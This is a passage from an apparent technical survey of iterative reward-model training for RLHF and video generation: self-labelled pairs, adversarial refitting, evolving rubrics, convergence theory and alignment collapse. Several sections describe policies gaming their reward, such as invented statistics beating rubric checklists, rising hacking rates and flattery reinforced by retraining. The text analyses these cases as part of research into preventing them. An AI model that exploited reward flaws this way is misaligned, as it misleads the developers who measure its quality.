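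$$r_t=\arg\max_r\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_t)-r(x,y_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the new policy's response and $y_{t-1}$ is the old policy's. The policy then trained on the last part with the updated reward model. No person or stronger model labelled the new pairs, so the only supervision for them is the assumption that later responses are better.

Two safeguards protect this assumption. The team saved policy snapshots during each update and kept the one that the current reward model preferred most often to the previous policy, stopping if that win rate was below 60%. It also discarded pairs in which the old reward model scored the new policy's response more than one standard deviation of the old policy's scores below the old policy's response.

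The corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and 54.1% after two, compared with 47.2% for three rounds against the fixed reward model. Part of this lead may come from choosing the best snapshot, which helped in the paper's ablations. Training a policy outside the loop is a better test of the reward model. A Mistral model won 42.0% of comparisons when trained with the original reward model and 46.8% when trained with the final version.

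The average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. All of that rise came from the reasoning category, which improved by 9.3 points, because the changes in the other three categories (+1.2, −1.2 and 0) cancelled out. The researchers suggest that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its before-and-after pairs were better training data for that category.

### When later responses are worse

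In the invented task, the policy trained at $\beta = 0.5$ gives the short correct answer 40% of the time and the long wrong one 60% of the time, while the starting model is right 99% of the time. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs with one answer from each and labels the trained policy's answer as better. In about 594 pairs, the policy's answer is wrong and the starting model's is correct. In about 4 pairs the reverse is true, and in the rest the two answers are the same. The labels therefore favour the long wrong answer by 594 to 4. Before this update, the reward model scored the wrong answer 2.5 points above the correct one. Fitting the new labels requires raising that lead to $\log(594/4)$, or 5.0 points.

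The filter makes this worse because it discards pairs in which the old reward model strongly prefers the earlier response. Here it discards the 4 pairs in which the policy had corrected a long wrong answer, and only their labels would have moved the new reward model in the right direction.

The result of 5.0 is no accident. If two responses $a$ and $b$ come from different policies, the probability that $a$ is the later one is

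$$\frac{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b)}{\pi_t(a)\,\pi_{t-1}(b)+\pi_t(b)\,\pi_{t-1}(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_{t-1}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_t(b)}{\pi_{t-1}(b)}\right)$$

This has exactly the form of the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward model that best predicts the labels is $\log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$ plus a constant for each prompt. If the policy had reached the ideal solution for the old reward, that quantity would equal $r_{t-1}/\beta$, and the update would only rescale the old reward model and keep all its errors.

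Any improvement must therefore come from departures from the ideal. DPO also changes responses that the reward model never scored, and the network's existing knowledge influences how they change. If these changes are mostly improvements, the new pairs contain information that the old reward model lacked. That would fit the gains in reasoning, but the labelling rule does not guarantee that the changes will be mostly improvements.

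Mutual-Taught's own experiments include cases where later responses were worse. In one test, the team divided the prompts for policy training into four parts and ran four updates:

| Policy update | Win rate over the previous policy, judged by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

After the fourth update, the reward model still preferred the new policy, although the outside measure had fallen by 4.6 points. The 60% threshold detected the decline, but the team chose it with the first update's 63.5% in mind, and another project might need a different value. An overall improvement can also hide a decline on one kind of task. In the main experiment, the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.2% before training to 70.7% at the end. A rule that always favours the later policy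 would label many of that policy's new mistakes as improvements.

The paper's proof that the procedure never gets worse assumes that the labels are unbiased, and that assumption is in doubt.

### Supervision from reference answers and human critiques

Other methods bring in outside information at every update. *Cooper* (2025) uses questions with known answers. In each step, GRPO trains the policy, then the reward model trains on one correct and one incorrect response to each question. A rule labels the responses by comparing their final answers with the reference. To get an incorrect response, an assistant language model rewrites a correct solution to make it wrong, trying again until the rule rejects the result. Questions without a valid pair are skipped. The constant updates are meant to make it harder for the policy to exploit any particular flaw in the reward model. But because the assistant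 model writes the incorrect responses, they may not include the kind that the policy has learned to exploit. The method can't be used for essays or advice, which have no reference answer to check responses against.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the policy is a reward model that writes a critique before giving a verdict, and a second model, MetaRM, scores the critiques. Only some of the prompts have human-written critiques. In each iteration, MetaRM first trains on fresh samples for those prompts, then scores samples for the rest. The human critiques stay the same while the samples change, so a limited set can supervise many updates. This only works if what MetaRM learns from prompts with human critiques also holds for prompts without them.

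### Training the reward model against the policy

In adversarial training, the policy is trained to earn a high score, while the reward model is trained to score the policy's responses below those in a trusted set. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial preference optimisation (APO) as an alternating game of this kind, in which the reward model adapts to the policy's responses without new human labels at every step. They recommend such methods because a reward model and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can come to rely on the same shortcuts.

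Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, apply a similar idea to video generation. A video diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps from a compressed representation called a *latent*. Their reward model scores these latents directly, which avoids decoding them into video but makes the reward easy to exploit. When they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter generator against a fixed reward model without safeguards, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. With continued training on real videos as a safeguard, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, but the *dynamic degree*, a measure of how much the videos move, fell from 68 to 28.

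CORE refits the reward model on the generator's latest samples. For each prompt, the training data contains a preferred video $v_+$ and a less preferred one $v_-$, and the generator adds its own sample $\hat v$. With all three at the same noise level, the reward model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(v_+)-r(\hat v)\big)\;-\;0.5\,\log\sigma\big(r(v_+)-r(v_-)\big)$$

The term with $\hat v$ trains the reward model to rank the preferred video above the generator's current output. By itself, this term would reward any feature that distinguishes existing videos from generated ones, even one no viewer would care about. The term with $v_-$ also trains the reward model to distinguish good existing videos from bad ones.

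The reward model takes ten training steps for every step of the generator. The generator then minimises $\max\big(0,\,r(v_+)-r(\hat v)\big)$, which is zero once the generated video $\hat v$ scores at least as high as the preferred video $v_+$. Two more loss terms, called anchors, keep the generator close to existing data. One continues the generator's original training on real videos, and the other pulls the reward model's internal features for $\hat v$ towards those for $v_+$.

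Refitting the reward model was not enough by itself. The researchers also tried runs that trained the generator toward a fixed score of 0.9 without a feature anchor. In one of them, the dynamic degree rose to 90 by step 300, then fell to 19 by step 750 as the generator came to produce nearly still videos. The reward model scored both real and generated latents at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training kept pushing it to score higher. With the relative target, this push stopped on 44% of steps. In a shorter comparison from a shared starting point, the dynamic degree was 57 with the fixed target, 69 with the relative target, and 82 to 85 with both the relative target and the feature anchor.

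The evidence that CORE prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence that it improves the videos overall. In the main results, it averages 84.1 on six quality measures, compared with 81.4 for the untrained generator. But an appendix meant to list every run doesn't include that result. The closest runs listed there, which use the full method with two anchor strengths, average 81.0 and 81.4.

Unlike Mutual-Taught, adversarial labelling assumes that the trusted examples are better than the policy's own outputs. This holds at first but fails once the policy surpasses the examples. Suppose reference answers are correct 90% of the time and the policy's answers 95% of the time. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, the policy's answer is correct 68% of the time, yet every label favours the reference. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to score correct answers lower. CORE's relative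 target reduces this danger by letting the generator stop improving once it matches the references, but it also gives the generator little incentive to surpass them.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

In some reward systems, a language model grades each response against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Developers can correct the reward by editing the rubric instead of refitting a scoring network. But a fixed rubric has the same weakness as a frozen reward model, because the policy learns to satisfy the wording of the criteria.

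*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of updating rubrics. RLER, from the 2025 research-agent project DR Tulu, adds criteria drawn from the current policy's responses. OpenRS (2026) writes criteria by comparing pairs of responses. Both change the judge's criteria, but not the method for turning its findings into a score.

Suppose a response with invented statistics earns 0.8 on each of five criteria, and an honest but plainer one earns 0.55. If we add a sixth criterion for accuracy, on which the dishonest response earns 0 and the honest one earns 1, their averages become 0.67 and 0.63, so the dishonest response still wins. If the system instead deducts 0.5 for invented facts, the scores are 0.3 and 0.55. Li and colleagues saw a similar difference between scoring methods in a small set of responses that claimed false authority. These responses averaged 0.96 on a checklist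 and 0.42 with a scorer that deducted points for flaws.

EvoRS can therefore revise the criteria, the scoring method and how it combines scores. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several changes. EvoRS then rescores the same responses with the current version and with each proposal. It adopts a proposal only if the proposal corrects the targeted weakness, leaves the scores of unproblematic responses mostly unchanged, and still distinguishes between responses to the same prompt.

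The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 120 steps. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model graded its responses during training, and three other language models judged the final policies. An audit counted known reward-hacking patterns, but the designer was not told which ones.

| Reward during training | Writing quality | Writing, hacking rate | Role-play quality | Role-play, hacking rate |
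|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| RLER | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| OpenRS | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In writing, EvoRS led the next best method by less than half a point. In role-play, every other method left the policy worse than before training. EvoRS also used a stronger designer than the other methods, whose rubrics came from the 27-billion-parameter model. In an ablation that partly controls for this, the same process could edit only the criteria, and the role-play score was 61.2, so most of the gain depended on changing the scoring as well.

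In another test, the team used the final version of the reward system from the first training step onward. The role-play score was 60.6, slightly below the untrained policy's. A reward system that suits a late policy may work poorly for an early one, or the policy may have learned the system's weaknesses over the 120 steps.

The new information in EvoRS comes from GPT-5.4. If the designer misses a flaw or treats it as a strength, the replay check won't help, because it tests proposals against the designer's own diagnosis. No people took part in the evaluation, so the results show only that language models preferred the policy's output. EvoRS did come first under each of the three final judges, so the result is unlikely to be due to one judge's unusual preferences.

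### How often to update

The methods differ greatly in how often they change the reward:

| Method | Source of the new information | When the reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | The order of the policies | After a policy update on about 20,000 prompts |
| Cooper | Reference answers | After every policy step |
| MetaRM | Human critiques | In every iteration, before scoring |
| CORE | Labelled videos | Ten steps before each generator step |
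| EvoRS | A stronger language model | At most once every five steps |

Frequent updates give the policy less time to exploit any one error, but they also change the goal before the policy has learned to meet it. Updating too often gave Ackermann and colleagues worse results, perhaps because PPO's value network couldn't adjust quickly enough. GRPO has no value network, which may make it better suited to frequent changes. It also compares responses to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't affect it. Asghari and colleagues' very frequent updates worked well, but each one included new labels from a stronger judge.

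Frequent updates can also set the two models chasing each other. Let $L$ be how much longer the policy's responses are than a set of reference responses, and $b$ the reward model's weight on length. Each policy step moves $L$ in the direction that $b$ rewards. Each reward model step lowers $b$ if the responses are too long and raises it if they are too short:

$$L_{t+1}=L_t+\alpha b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-\gamma L_t$$

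With a fixed reward model, $\gamma$ is zero and the responses grow longer without limit. With updates, $b$ keeps falling while the responses are too long. By the time they reach the right length, $b$ is well below zero, so the policy then makes them too short. The swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha\gamma}$ per step, which makes them about nine times as large after 20 steps when $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$.

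If the policy always trains on the refreshed weight $b_{t+1}$ instead of $b_t$, the swings stop growing, though they don't die out. If a penalty also removes a tenth of $L$ at every step, the swings shrink to about a third of their size in 20 steps. MetaRM and CORE both refresh the reward before using it, and CORE's anchors act like the penalty. In the CORE runs without the feature anchor, movement rose well above its starting level and then fell far below it. This looks like the beginning of such a swing, but the runs ended too early to be sure.

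A penalty of this kind restrains the policy but does not account for how the policy's responses will affect the reward model's later training. Foresighted policy optimisation includes this effect on the next reward model when it updates the policy.

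## When the rounds settle, and on what

A reward model and a policy that keep adapting to each other can swing back and forth without settling, as in the length example. Developers need to know when the rounds will settle and whether the result will be good.

### Three meanings of convergence

A developer might say that a loop has converged when any of these is true:

- The reward model stops changing when developers retrain it.
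- The policy stops improving by an independent measure, such as fresh human comparisons.
- The reward model agrees with the judges about the responses that the policy now writes.

A reward model can stop changing while the policy is still improving. Suppose the reward model in the invented question-answering task has reached $r = 2.2c$, and the policy answers a harder question correctly 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and the KL penalty measured from the latest policy, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{2.2}$, or about 9. The share of correct answers rises to 50%, then 90%, then 99%. The judges have the same preference in every round, so retraining doesn't change the reward model.

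A reward model can also stop changing while its predictions still don't match the judges' choices. If the policy now writes every answer, right or wrong, in 100 words, the small network that can only measure length predicts 50% for every pair, although judges choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time. Retraining on these pairs doesn't change the network, because adjusting the weight on length can't lower the loss when all the answers are the same length.

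Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee good answers. If the policy has narrowed to a single wrong answer, every pair contains two copies of it. Judges choose at random, the reward model correctly predicts 50%, and further rounds change nothing.

### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Its example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant more interest, and so makes default more likely. Reward models also fit this description, because their scores shape the policy that writes the next batch of responses.

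Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters in round $t$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ the distribution of data that results from using it. Retraining on the latest data gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is *stable* if this step returns the same parameters. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The smoothness $s$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The curvature $\gamma$ is the least that the loss curves upwards in any direction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

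$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\text{stable}}\|\;\le\;q\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{\text{stable}}\|,\qquad q=\frac{\varepsilon s}{\gamma}$$

If $q$ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After four rounds, at most one sixteenth of the original gap remains if $q = 0.5$, but the gap can double if $q = 1.2$. Since $q$ describes the worst case, a loop may still settle when $q$ is above 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

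A weaker KL penalty makes the policy more sensitive to small changes in the reward model. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting model, and retraining the reward model changes the score gap between them from 0.01 to −0.01. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy's probability of writing the first response falls by half a percentage point. At $\beta = 0.001$, it falls from 99.995% to 0.005%, so the next batch of data looks completely different.

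Such abrupt responses can leave a loop with no stable model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a real example of such a threshold from medicine, where physicians intervene once a patient's predicted risk passes a fixed level. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar threshold, because a tiny change in score can change which response the system returns.

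Keeping old data can help a loop settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. For example, suppose each retraining overshoots, so that a gap of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and reaches 2.07 after four rounds. If the developer instead fits the average of the last two rounds' data, the gap goes from 1 to −1.2, 0.12, 0.65 and −0.46, and keeps shrinking overall. Averaging works here because the errors have opposite signs. If each retraining pushed the gap further in the same direction, averaging two rounds would only slow the growth.

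All of this assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that the model comes close to the stable point, and only if $q$ is below one half. The number of samples this guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. Language has far more than 10 dimensions, and even in 10, halving the allowed distance from the stable point takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

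### A stable model need not be the best one

A stable model makes the best predictions for the data that it gives rise to, but another model might give rise to data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction itself shifts the coin. The stable and optimal values are

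$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The optimum is 0.33. The optimal model overstates the coin's bias, but its more extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. The stable and optimal points are close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data.

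"Optimal" here means only that the reward model predicts judges' choices accurately. A reward model could become more accurate by leading the policy to write more pairs with an obvious winner, for example by writing more bad responses. Neither definition measures the policy's quality, so developers have to measure that separately.

### Which assumptions reward models break

The condition on $q$ requires a *strongly convex* loss, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction. The Bradley-Terry loss isn't strongly convex, since adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. The first batch in the invented task also left a line of solutions, $a + 1.7b = 2.2$, with the same loss. Even where the data determine a score gap, the curvature with respect to that gap can be small. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model predicts 50% but about 0.01 when it predicts 99%.

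A penalty on large weights adds curvature, but a weak penalty adds little, so $q$, which is inversely proportional to $\gamma$, can stay large. A neural network can also produce identical scores with different parameters, for example when its internal units are reordered, so there may be no unique best setting. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this difficulty by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits reward models because they affect a policy only through their scores.

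The smoothness assumption also fits text poorly, because inserting the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the framework to repeated RLHF and conclude that PPO training doesn't generally meet the sensitivity condition. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a real project will settle, but it helps explain why a stronger KL penalty or pooled data might steady one.

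In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) also need strong convexity to analyze how a policy influences later reward models. Even with that assumption and a linear reward model, they find an equilibrium worse than the best available one. In their small neural-network experiments, poor outcomes were especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent what people valued.

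### Guarantees for repeated preference learning

A separate line of theory studies the whole loop of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy. It makes stronger assumptions about the judges and proves more about the policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward $r^*$ is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Its objective includes the KL penalty, so the best policy is $\rho\,e^{r^*/\beta}$.

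In each round, their method fits the reward to all comparisons so far and computes the ideal policy for that fit, always starting from $\rho$. It then collects comparisons between responses from this policy and responses from a second one. The choice of second policy depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the existing comparisons determine the reward differences that matter. If coverage is good, the second policy can be a fixed reference, such as the starting model. Otherwise, it has to *explore*, meaning it writes responses whose reward relative to the main policy's is still uncertain.

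For a pair of responses whose features differ by $v$, the squared uncertainty is

$$u^2=v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Delta f\,\Delta f^{\top}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the difference in features within each pair collected so far and $\lambda$ is a small constant. In the invented task, a short correct answer and a long wrong one differ by 1 in correctness and −3 in length. With $\lambda = 1$, the squared uncertainty about this pair is 10 before any data arrive. A thousand pairs like those in the first batch, which differ by 1 and 1.7, reduce it only to 5.7. Ten pairs of the new kind then reduce it to 0.1.

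The guarantee holds because the number of such surprises is limited. Each uncertain pair that people judge reduces the uncertainty in its direction, and $d$ features allow only $d$ independent directions. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with exploration, the loop gets close to the best policy without any coverage at the start. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of comparisons needed, and doubling the number of features roughly quadruples it.

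The guarantee requires many comparisons and rounds in practice. The number of comparisons also grows with $(2+e^{B}+e^{-B})^2$, where $B$ limits the size of the scores. Raising $B$ from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 870. The number of rounds is the smallest $n$ for which $n \ge d\log n$, evidently excluding $n=1$, which gives 36 rounds for $d=10$ features. By comparison, Llama 3 went through six rounds. The theorem guarantees only that *some* round produces a good policy, which might not be the last, so the method ends by choosing the best policy on a validation set.

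Later work reduces some of these difficulties. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that guarantees that grow exponentially with reward size soon become meaningless, since judges often prefer one response almost unanimously. Its exploration method avoids this growth. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also avoids exponential growth, by exploring only the reward differences that matter for improving the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its exploration bonus on the comparisons already collected, so that it explores under-covered directions more.

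Other results suggest that deliberate exploration may be unnecessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use the policy that looks best in each round and compare its responses with the starting model's. Their bound on total *regret*, the shortfall from the best policy added up over all rounds, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It grows this slowly because, under the KL penalty, the ideal policy never rules out a response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its probability for any response stays within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the starting model's. But the regret bound contains the same factor, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$, so the bound is uninformative when the penalty is weak.

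In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain why collecting responses from the latest policy can work so well. They analyse DPO when each batch comes entirely from the current policy. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $C$ is the batch size that the initial coverage requires, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of $4.6\,C$ comparisons. In the worst case, a method that uses only the starting model's responses needs on the order of $10{,}000\,C$. Kim and colleagues also design a sampling method that needs only two rounds.

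The weak point is $C$, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) doubt that good coverage is realistic for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma chat models with 7 and 2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues' exponential convergence begins only once a batch is large enough, and it is hard to know whether a given project's batches meet that condition.

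The results that assume Bradley-Terry judges also take the judges' reward as the goal, including any biases in it.

### Preferences that no score can fit

Some preferences can't be expressed as scores. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, every response wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when all three scores are equal, and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. More judgements in the same proportions won't change this in any later round.

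Such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labellers are enough. If one ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a single judge can also produce a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons. The paper adds that identifying the types of annotator in a crowd takes rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise choices can't reveal them.

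Scores can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. Matching the exact percentages is harder. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that it requires the log-odds to add up to zero around every loop of responses. Here they add up to $3\times0.85$, or 2.5. The paper also explains that this test can't detect bias, because a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats satisfies it even where that preference outweighs quality.

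If the three pairs are not equally common, the loop may never settle. Suppose all three responses are equally likely under the starting model, $\beta = 0.25$, and developers retrain only on the latest batch. If a policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, most of the pairs it produces contain A. Since C usually beats A, the best fit ranks C first, and the next policy writes C about 90% of the time. The next fit ranks B first, and the one after that ranks A first. Each new policy beats the one before it in more than 60% of comparisons, yet after three rounds the policy is back to writing mostly A.

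A pairwise reward model, or *general preference model*, can represent cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that computes a number $s(y,y')$ for each pair, with $s(y',y) = -s(y,y')$. For the cycle above, the model could place the three responses evenly around a circle, with each one beating the next clockwise.

When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so Ye and colleagues define the goal using a game between two policies. Each policy is rewarded for writing the response that judges prefer and receives a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The game has a single *Nash equilibrium*, in which both sides use the same policy and neither can do better by changing alone. When the penalty is negligible, no rival policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C a third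 of the time each.

Equal Bradley-Terry scores would instead leave the starting model unchanged. If the starting model wrote A 80% of the time, the trained policy would too, and a policy that always wrote C would beat it 64% of the time.

Ye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on RewardBench, using the same preference data and the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 network. The general preference model scored 94.8% on reasoning and the Bradley-Terry model scored 87.8%, while their scores in the other three categories differed by less than 2 points. The higher reasoning score is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence of cycles, because a benchmark with one correct choice per pair contains no cycles. The general preference model may do better simply because it sees both answers at once.

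Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound also covers general preference models, so the lack of a scalar reward doesn't rule out convergence. The rounds move toward a mixture of responses that no alternative can beat, though some of the judges may dislike parts of it.

### When to stop

Real projects can't compute $q$ or check their coverage, so they have to decide from comparisons whether to pay for another round. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near one half is

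$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1000}}=0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. If the new policy's true win rate over the previous one is 52%, a test of this size usually can't distinguish it from no gain.

| True win rate | Chance that 1,000 comparisons show a clear gain | Comparisons needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 24% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 47% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 89% | 800 |

These figures assume independent judgements. If each judge compares many responses to the same few prompts, the real margin is wider.

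Developers should not stop at the first round without a clear gain, because small gains add up, as they did for Meta's chat model before launch. Five rounds that each win 52% of comparisons with the previous policy amount to a 60% win rate over the original one. Developers should therefore also compare each new policy with a fixed earlier one, perhaps from three rounds back. This also guards against cycles, in which each policy beats the previous one but training ends up back where it started.

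Before a round begins, the developer can decide on the smallest gain that would justify the round, say a win rate of 53%. If 1,000 comparisons then give 49%, with an interval from 46% to 52%, a worthwhile gain is unlikely and the developer has good reason to stop. A result of 51% gives an interval from 48% to 54%, which leaves open whether the gain is worthwhile. The developer can then collect more comparisons or look at the results against the older policy. Wolf and colleagues' gains shrank after three rounds, but one small simulation is not enough reason to fix the number of rounds in advance.

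If the policy has stopped improving, the next step is to check whether the reward model's predicted probabilities match judges' choices on fresh pairs. If they don't, another round may help once the policy restarts from an earlier snapshot. If they do, and the answers in those pairs still vary in quality, the problem is probably in the policy's training, and more comparisons won't fix it. If the answers hardly vary, a match is weak evidence, because the policy may have narrowed to one kind of answer. Judges who didn't supply the training labels should make at least some of these comparisons.

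The developer also has to choose which version to keep, because the last one may not be the best. The version with the highest win rate is usually not as good as that rate suggests. If five versions are equally good and each has a separate test of 1,000 comparisons against the same older policy, the highest win rate will be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. Testing only the chosen version in a final set of comparisons on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

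## How the loop can make the reward worse

Fresh judgements are supposed to correct the reward model, but retraining can also leave developers with a worse reward than they had before. Gauthier and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which they call *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces them. (Other researchers use the same name for a loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning.)

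### How accurate feedback can preserve an error

The loop can make the reward model worse even when the judges are accurate, because they see only what the policy writes. Retraining should lower the score of an overrated response that the judges see, but the policy's responses may not differ in the way needed to reveal the error.

The simplest model in the paper involves no language. A response is a list of numbers, the reward model computes a weighted sum of them, and judges report the response's true quality. Suppose that there are only two features, detail $d$ and flattery $f$, and that quality peaks at 2 units of detail and no flattery:

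$$U(d,f)=10\,e^{-0.3\,[(d-2)^2+f^2]}$$

The first reward model gives detail a weight of 0.4 and mistakenly gives flattery a weight of 0.2. A penalty of $0.1(d^2+f^2)$, where $d$ and $f$ are the amounts of detail and flattery, replaces the KL penalty. The policy's reward minus this penalty is highest when the amount of each feature is five times its weight.

| | Weights on detail and flattery | Policy's response | Reward model's score | True quality |
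|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.40 and 0.20 | 2.0 detail, 1.0 flattery | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| After the loop settles | 0.66 and 0.33 | 3.3 detail, 1.6 flattery | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The first response scores 1.0, far below its true quality of 7.4, so retraining raises the weights. Every response contains twice as much detail as flattery, so both weights rise in the same proportion, and the next policy adds more of both. The loop settles when the reward model's scores exactly equal the true quality of everything the policy writes. More judgements of these responses would then change nothing, even though quality has fallen by almost two-thirds.

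Gauthier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including small training steps, a loop of this kind keeps the original ratio between the weights and overshoots the best response available at that ratio. Judging some responses that are detailed but contain no flattery would show that flattery does harm. Even then, a weighted sum would have the wrong shape, because it can't rise to a peak and then fall.

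### The term that ordinary training leaves out

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. The policy writes the responses that the reward model learns from, so the retrained reward model depends on $\theta$:

$$\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on one response, and a penalty on large weights usually accompanies it. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the policy's usual objective, its average score minus the KL penalty. After retraining, its value is $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. A change in $\theta$ affects this value in two ways, which the chain rule separates:

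$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the effect of writing different responses while the reward model stays the same. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call *parameter steering*, is the effect of those responses on the next reward model.

PPO leaves out the steering term because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. The term is also hard to compute, because it depends on how judges would rate responses they haven't seen yet and requires inverting $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss. For a reward model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries.

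Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term is equivalent to training on a corrected reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\bar g\cdot I(x,y),\qquad I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

The vector $I$, an *influence function*, describes how the reward model's parameters would move if this response counted slightly more in training. The vector $\bar g$ describes how the policy's average score depends on those parameters. Their product is positive if training more on the response would raise the average score, and negative if it would lower it. When judges rate responses directly and the reward model already scores a response correctly, the correction is zero.

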